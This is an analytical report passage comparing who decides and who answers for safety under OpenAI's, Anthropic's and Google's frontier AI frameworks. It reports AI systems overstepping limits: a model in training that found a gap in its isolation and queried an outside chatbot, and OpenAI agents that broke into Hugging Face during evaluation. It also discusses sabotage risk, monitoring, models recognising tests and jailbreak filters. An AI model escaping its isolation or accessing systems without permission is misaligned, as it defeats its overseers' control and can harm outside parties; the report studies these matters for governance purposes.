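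Neither framework names the Model Spec's owner, so an outsider can't tell who must change the document, or the training based on it, when a test shows a model behaving badly. The Safety Advisory Group can call for better safeguards, but the Preparedness Framework does not identify who has to build them.

OpenAI does not rely on training alone to prevent harm. On 18 November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the company's reasoning in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. Once employees use the model in their daily work, it can reach the company's source code and internal messages, so OpenAI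 has to rely more on alignment. A model must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer document that the European Code requires. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The two frameworks overlap but differ in what they cover and require.

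| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the gravest risks | Compliance with SB 53 and the European Code |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; loss of control |
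| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, but none for manipulation |
| Models | Frontier models for release, and some agents used only inside OpenAI | Mainly models that OpenAI has released |
| Response to the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release if the residual risk is unacceptable |

For cyber and biological risks, the second and third tiers match High and Critical almost word for word. The tiers for loss of control are mostly new, and OpenAI describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

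This framework covers manipulation, which the European Code requires signatories to assess, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is partly reasonable, because a single message in an influence campaign can look harmless, and the campaign may be visible only across many accounts. But the approach leaves manipulation almost entirely to the people who respond to harm. Because the framework sets no threshold for manipulation, no test result would oblige OpenAI to delay a persuasive model.

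The half-page section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, the American operating company, responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. The section does not name any executive who owns a risk, monitors the risk owners or audits the arrangements, and it refers readers to Appendix B for more detail.

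The framework mentions officers only in its next section, on changing the document. The Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, the Safety Advisory Group and senior executives may all propose updates. The legal department runs the update process.

OpenAI may assign the European Code's four responsibilities in the fuller document for the AI Office. But an employee or journalist could not tell from the public version whom to hold responsible for a failed safeguard.

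### The incident response plan

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also outlines the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers more kinds of incident than the law requires companies to report. A separate plan covers cybersecurity.

OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. During triage, staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, judge how severe it is and notify the right teams. Response teams contain the harm and investigate its cause, scope and effects. Afterwards OpenAI makes longer-term repairs, and it may hold a retrospective to record lessons. Staff also check whether the law requires a report and, if so, gather the information for the authorities before the deadline.

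In the pathogen example, a user might report that the released model had given out usable instructions. Under the plan, the report would go from the support desk to investigators and, if necessary, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The outline doesn't specify who declares the incident, who leads the response or who can withdraw the model. These are the most important decisions for a company to make beforehand, because the deadlines start while the facts are still unclear.

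OpenAI has been more precise about models that misbehave during research. Under the rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. 日本時事新聞 reported that the company has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

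In an incident on 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The delay came when somebody had to decide whether to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the teams took far longer than it allowed.

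The Safety Advisory Group has a stronger role in incident disclosure than in releases. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and if staff disagree, the group decides. This process applies only to voluntary disclosure.

OpenAI has done less to rehearse its response. Its 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red teaming, which OpenAI considered more durable. This is an odd choice for a preparedness framework, because red teaming tests whether a filter fails but not whether staff know whom to call when it does, as a drill would.

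### Criticism, and the reasons for a rewrite

OpenAI said it revised the framework in 2025 partly because its models had until then been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, and this was about to change. It was also releasing models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But he called it "underspecified", because it mostly does not state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and he judged its plans for misaligned models inadequate. The framework's text supports the first criticism, since it gives no figures in advance and OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard when it plans a deployment. The safeguards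 it lists are only illustrations, and OpenAI says many of the techniques need more research. That is a fair reason not to prescribe methods yet, but it doesn't explain why the company can't commit to a minimum result.

SB 53's penalties for breaking a published framework apply to the Frontier Governance Framework, but several of the stronger promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework, including the halt to development at Critical and the Safety Advisory Group's duty to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. In its sharpest criticism, Not For Private Gain therefore calls the newer governance framework "watered-down" and questions OpenAI's commitment to whatever it omits. OpenAI answers that the governance framework was meant only to meet the legal baseline and that the Preparedness Framework goes further by choice, and the two descriptions can both be true. The reference to Appendix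 B might make some of its rules subject to SB 53, but no court has decided that.

The campaign also complains that OpenAI let the Preparedness Framework go out of date. The company had promised to review it at least once a year and "potentially" update it, so leaving the text unchanged does not by itself break the promise. The missing standards for Critical models are a more serious failing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework's purpose as identifying progress and then planning what to do about it, but OpenAI had to work out these standards while it already had such a model in development.

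In August 2026 OpenAI accepted that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The new version is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security across both training and deployment. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises independent testing only where it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In November 2026 Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce started assessing OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines the terms. The four organisations can check the work more closely than a part-time board committee can, but the chief executive still decides whether to release a model, subject to the committee.

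## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the people who run it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares decisions on releases with the Responsible Scaling Officer, whereas OpenAI's chief executive decides with advice from a committee. Their powers at Anthropic come from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised eight times since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

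The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the rules in California, New York and Europe. The penalties in California's SB 53 for breaking a published framework therefore apply most clearly to the compliance framework, much as they do to the newer of OpenAI's two frameworks.

### From safety levels to company plans

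Versions 1 and 2 relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not apply those safeguards in time. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

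Anthropic loosened some of these rules well before it replaced them. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, its tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2 then doubled the interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed margin. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are persuasive, such as that rushed tests can be worse than slightly later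 ones. But the company was loosening rules that it had written itself and found inconvenient.

Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The policy still calls Anthropic's present protections "ASL-3", but it no longer lists the safeguards that future models will need. The recommendations instead call for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, which is close to a safety case. This is more flexible than a list and gives more influence to the people who decide whether an argument is strong.

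### The four capability thresholds

The policy sets out its thresholds in a table, with Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls and security | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
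| **New chemical and biological weapons:** the model replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists on a well-funded team | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** the model has enough access and ability that serious sabotage is plausible | Describe the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring in Risk Reports | Argue strongly that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
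| **Automated research:** AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess alignment, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Argue strongly that neither top-tier states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

The last recommendation would probably require controls that even a developer's chief executive could not bypass. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has nothing comparable.

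The automated research threshold matters most for the division of responsibility because it can make outside review compulsory. A model crosses it if it could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as crossed if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they did in the fastest extended period on record without such help. For this second test, automation must also plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the computing power and three times the efficiency), a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

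Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, the company has not crossed the threshold if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much the tools contribute. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without speeding up. It also admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". This is a problem because the threshold determines when outsiders must check the company's work.

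The table omits cyberattacks, although OpenAI tracks them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with them.

### Public goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, and the public gets a redacted version. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report its progress and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

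One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as effective as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October version of the Roadmap added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027.

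A goal like the one on jailbreaks is much easier to check than a promise of adequate safeguards, although Anthropic itself graded the result. If the company misses a goal, the policy requires it only to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every model available to the public and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. These internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction.

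If one of the models resembled the one in the pathogen example, Anthropic's experts would assess the danger and draft the report. They would describe the test results, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justified that risk. Colleagues would then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic would usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments would go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans for development or release can go ahead. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree.

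They then send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. Normally the board and the Trust only receive notice, but both must approve the report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that the model's marginal risk is low, given what rivals have already built. This check is sensible because a company with close competitors could make that argument about almost any model. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether a decision relies heavily on the argument.

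External review is compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outside researcher could not judge the report's conclusions from the public version. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can declare that the redactions are that extensive. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. It had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time.

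The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes the external review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but the review would still come after the executives' decision.

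Anthropic can release a new model before its next Risk Report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer proposes changes to it, interprets it, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, handles reports of violations, and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. This is a much stronger position than that of OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, who has no formal part in those decisions.

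The first officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who was then its chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name the officer.

A founder who combines the post with a senior technical job understands the models, can get staff and computing power for safety work, and is difficult to ignore. But a chief science officer has an interest in the research going ahead. This overlap helps explain why Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first or second line of defence. The European Code, which Anthropic has signed, suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research. Anthropic could follow that suggestion by giving the monitoring job to someone else, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention such a person.

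### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic's employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients, who must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This matters because the officer approves the decisions that employees are most likely to question.

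Anthropic must promptly investigate reported breaches of the policy, correct any it confirms, and protect the people who reported them from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates, which also cover unfounded complaints. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In early 2026 the company introduced a way for staff to ask informally whether something might break the policy. Non-disparagement clauses in its agreements with current and former employees can't prevent them from raising safety concerns.

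Employees need information to notice a breach. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted one. All staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full version until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

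### The teams that train, test and monitor Claude

The policy assigns its tasks to "subject matter experts" and names no teams, so other sources are needed to show who does the daily work. Prevention begins with Claude's character. Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to act, and why, in a public constitution. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, led this work and was the main author of the version published in January 2026. Researchers use the constitution in training. As a check on them, Anthropic plans to search its development logs for training data or processes that conflict with the constitution (fourth row of the threshold table).

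The value of this kind of prevention depends on whether good behaviour carries over from training to unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it improved on that test but not in separate audits.

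So explaining the reasons for good behaviour to a model seems to work better than drilling it on the right answers, and a developer that trains on its own tests could easily overestimate how safe its model is. But this evidence is limited because it comes from one test of older models, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers are less optimistic. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a strong reason to have other people test the model and to monitor its behaviour after release.

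Anthropic's alignment researchers assess how Claude tends to behave, while its Frontier Red Team examines how much damage Claude could do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team stress-tests models and studies their implications for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. This work partly makes up for the missing row in the threshold table.

The Safeguards team builds the protections around the released model and deals with misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of protection that it planned for ASL-3. If a novice asked for help with a pathogen, access controls would limit what that kind of user could do. Filters would check the request, and the answer as the model wrote it. Slower monitoring would examine the conversation afterwards. If a jailbreak succeeded anyway, staff would retrain the filters against it, and could change the model's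 instructions as a stopgap. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was hiring analysts in July 2026 to prevent nuclear, chemical and biological misuse.

The Responsible Scaling Policy contains no plan for a serious incident. It does not specify who would declare an incident, lead the response or withdraw the model. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic has to cover incident response in its other framework.

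### What the Risk Reports and their reviewers found

METR, which helped Anthropic write the first version of the policy, has been the company's main outside reviewer. In early 2026 it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic showed METR an unredacted copy and prepared a revised version during the review, as METR (2026) described in March. Anthropic published its first full Risk Report in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published an updated review that accounted for them. The policy required neither review, so outside criticism was already improving the reports before it became compulsory.

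Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages, in August 2026. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds a safety case from a chain of claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the resulting harm. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The section includes a review by Claude, which is a poor substitute for an independent reader. Anthropic itself warns, in its recommendations to the industry, that highly capable models might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment.

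*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters, and revised its past assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. The gap shows why a written list of barriers is not enough, since Anthropic had promised to maintain these filters and believed it was doing so.

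The reviewers' independence has limits. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and the METR team changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had much greater access for its November review of the section on automated research, but less freedom to publish. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had reported that AI progress was speeding up by a factor of less than two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts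 that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

Readers can't check this for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

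On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have crossed the threshold. The statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether external review is now required, because the rule applies to reports that cover a model over the threshold and Anthropic has not identified one. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and the Trust could settle the question by requesting a review.

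### Whether version 3 broke a promise

Critics charge that Anthropic broke its word when it removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions did contain that commitment, and it applied regardless of what competitors did. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to keep it. Version 3 commits the company to delay only in limited circumstances that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead.

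Anthropic (2026) answered that the old promise had become a collective-action problem, in which a step would help if every company took it but might do harm if only one did. If Anthropic stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and some of its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous, and the political climate in the United States favoured growth over regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were also more than any single company could achieve. RAND, a research organisation, judged that it was "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights from the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would betray the policy's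 purpose.

The argument is strongest on security, where no company can do alone what RAND describes. It is weaker on the pause, because Anthropic can always stop its own work. Whether a pause by one developer would make the world safer depends on how rivals would react, and nobody has good evidence about that. In Anthropic's account, safety also depends on the company staying at the frontier, which is a convenient conclusion for a company that sells frontier models. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement making a similar complaint in November, ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering. The signatories accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about.

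GovAI's assessment partly supports both sides. It confirms that the original policy included a commitment to pause, but it also credits such frameworks with laying the foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe, which supports Anthropic's claim that its policy has influenced others. The assessment also notes that procedural duties, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, continued through every version up to 2.2. These duties remain in version 3, so the rewrite changed what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model much more than it changed who decides.

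Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it. On 30 November the company did so, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that halting AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, and proposed laws to limit its speed. The pause shows that Anthropic will still give up some revenue for safety without a binding promise. But version 3.4 sets no condition for ending a voluntary pause, so the company can resume releases whenever its leaders judge that it is ready.

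## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company tests a model and judges its risk, but it leaves the final decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is. Anthropic's policy is more specific, giving that decision to two identifiable positions.

The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) found that it was still the newest in late September. Earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, but this one refers only to Google. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher notes this change and tentatively welcomes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, does not appear to have written a separate compliance framework. If this is also Google's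 published framework under California's SB 53, the law's penalties could apply to breaking any promise in it, though many are loosely worded.

### Tracked levels, critical levels and alert thresholds

Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need.

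Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical levels. A model that reaches a tracked level already poses a danger of "significant but not severe" harm. An alert threshold sits just below a critical level, and crossing it means that a model may reach the critical level, where the danger is greater, before Google's next full assessment.

| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security at the critical level |
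|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | None | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
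| AI research and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | **Acceleration:** has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. **Automation:** can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation |

The security levels follow a RAND scale, on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. Google added level 2+, which supplements level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures include background checks, searches for tampering in the training data, and incident responders on call around the clock.

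*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A test result could therefore delay a persuasive model under Google's framework, but not under either of OpenAI's.

The GovAI researcher praises the tracked levels for making Google manage risks before they become severe, and thinks other companies should consider something similar. But the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google doesn't explain what the difference means in practice. The difference matters because a model needs a safety case only at the critical level. Better definitions might not settle every case, since Google acknowledged in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm from such weapons were "highly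 uncertain". The researcher also finds the tracked level for misalignment vague, because Google doesn't indicate which tests would show that a model had reached it. The researcher considers this level arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Google's process has five steps. Suppose that it has trained a new Gemini model that might help a novice make a known pathogen.

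Staff look for ways models could do significant or severe harm and write specific scenarios for each. When assessing weapons risks from Gemini 3 Pro, Google drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own judgement.

**Assessing inherent risk.** Inherent risk is the risk a model poses before any safeguards. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities that the scenarios require. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power, because users may later build more capable systems around it. Google can also measure how much a model speeds up AI research by looking at its own progress, since it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up research than it does.

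Updated versions get a lighter check after each round of post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. They need a new full assessment only if their abilities have grown materially in a way that could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the earlier version's risk. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new model on 10 November. If Carbon shares its original training run with Gemini 4 Argon, released in September, the framework would not automatically require a second full assessment.

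**Mitigating the risk.** Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft and tampering. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with the model, or what it can do by itself.

**Assessing residual risk.** Staff test the safeguards by attacking them and estimate what risk remains. They consider how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models can do. If the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case.

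**Deciding whether to accept the risk.** A model below every threshold passes automatically. If the pathogen model has reached a threshold, Google can release it only after the governance function decides that the residual risk is acceptable.

Google can treat a model as more acceptable if another company has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, because Google's model then probably adds little risk. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Trust to rely heavily on this argument, but Google has no similar requirement. Google also acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it weighs safety against innovation, so the outcome depends heavily on who makes these judgments.

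### What an alert sets in motion

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Google defines this plan as preparation for future models that reach the critical level, so it does not cover incident handling. In most cases, it consists of applying the safeguards early. If the pathogen model crossed an alert threshold, staff might strengthen its filters and security even though it could not yet give a novice significant help.

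In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for cyberattack capability. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. The alert worked as intended because it gave Google time to prepare.

The response plan may also be to move the alert threshold, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company under pressure to release could also do it to put off expensive work. Version 3.1 does not specify who must approve the change.

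Google describes its response to real incidents much more briefly. Staff monitor models after release and use what they learn to update the safeguards and the safety case. If the safety case changes materially, the governance function reviews it again. Google also "aims" to inform the authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework does not identify who declares an incident, who leads the response or who can withdraw a model.

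### Release, internal use and further development

Google's requirements depend on where the model will run and on whether the danger comes from its users or from the model itself.

| Use of a model that has reached a threshold | Misuse risks | AI research and misalignment risks |
|---|---|---|
| External release | Deployment safeguards, a review of residual risk and adequate security | The same |
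| High-risk internal use | Adequate security | Deployment safeguards, a review of residual risk and adequate security |
| Further development | Adequate security | Adequate security |

High-risk internal use means giving employees the model for work that could make a severe threat possible, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. A novice outside Google can't misuse a model that only employees can reach, and Google believes background checks and access limits are enough to deal with malicious insiders. A misaligned model could do damage without a malicious person's involvement, so Google extends the review to internal use for that risk.

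At the tracked level for misalignment, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including from internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It can accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

Google's acceptance rules are weakest during development, when they require only adequate security for the model's weights. OpenAI's agents were at that stage, still under evaluation, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Google's general practice is to apply some safeguards during training, but it does not explicitly promise to halt development, whereas OpenAI does for models with Critical capability.

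Even the security levels are recommendations. Google can use a lower level if its security matches other companies' protection of similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues that strict security does little good unless the whole industry adopts it, especially level 4 for automated research. Anthropic argues much the same about its own industry-wide recommendations. The argument is reasonable for theft, since a thief can target the least protected company, but it lets each company treat its rivals' standard as good enough.

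### Who reviews a launch

The framework's governance section is three sentences long. Google states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that it has legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. The GovAI researcher objects that readers can't tell who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google's wording resembles the European Code's, and Google, like OpenAI, may give the AI Office a fuller account.

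Version 2.0 of the framework required a "corporate governance body" to approve the safety case before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). It named three bodies that might review a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council. In 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who was in charge of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Version 3.1 added a governance section but names none of the three councils, so it gives the public less information about who decides than version 2.0 did a year earlier.

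Google has also moved the teams that support these decisions. In 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had already moved to a central Trust and Safety team, which was doing more AI testing.

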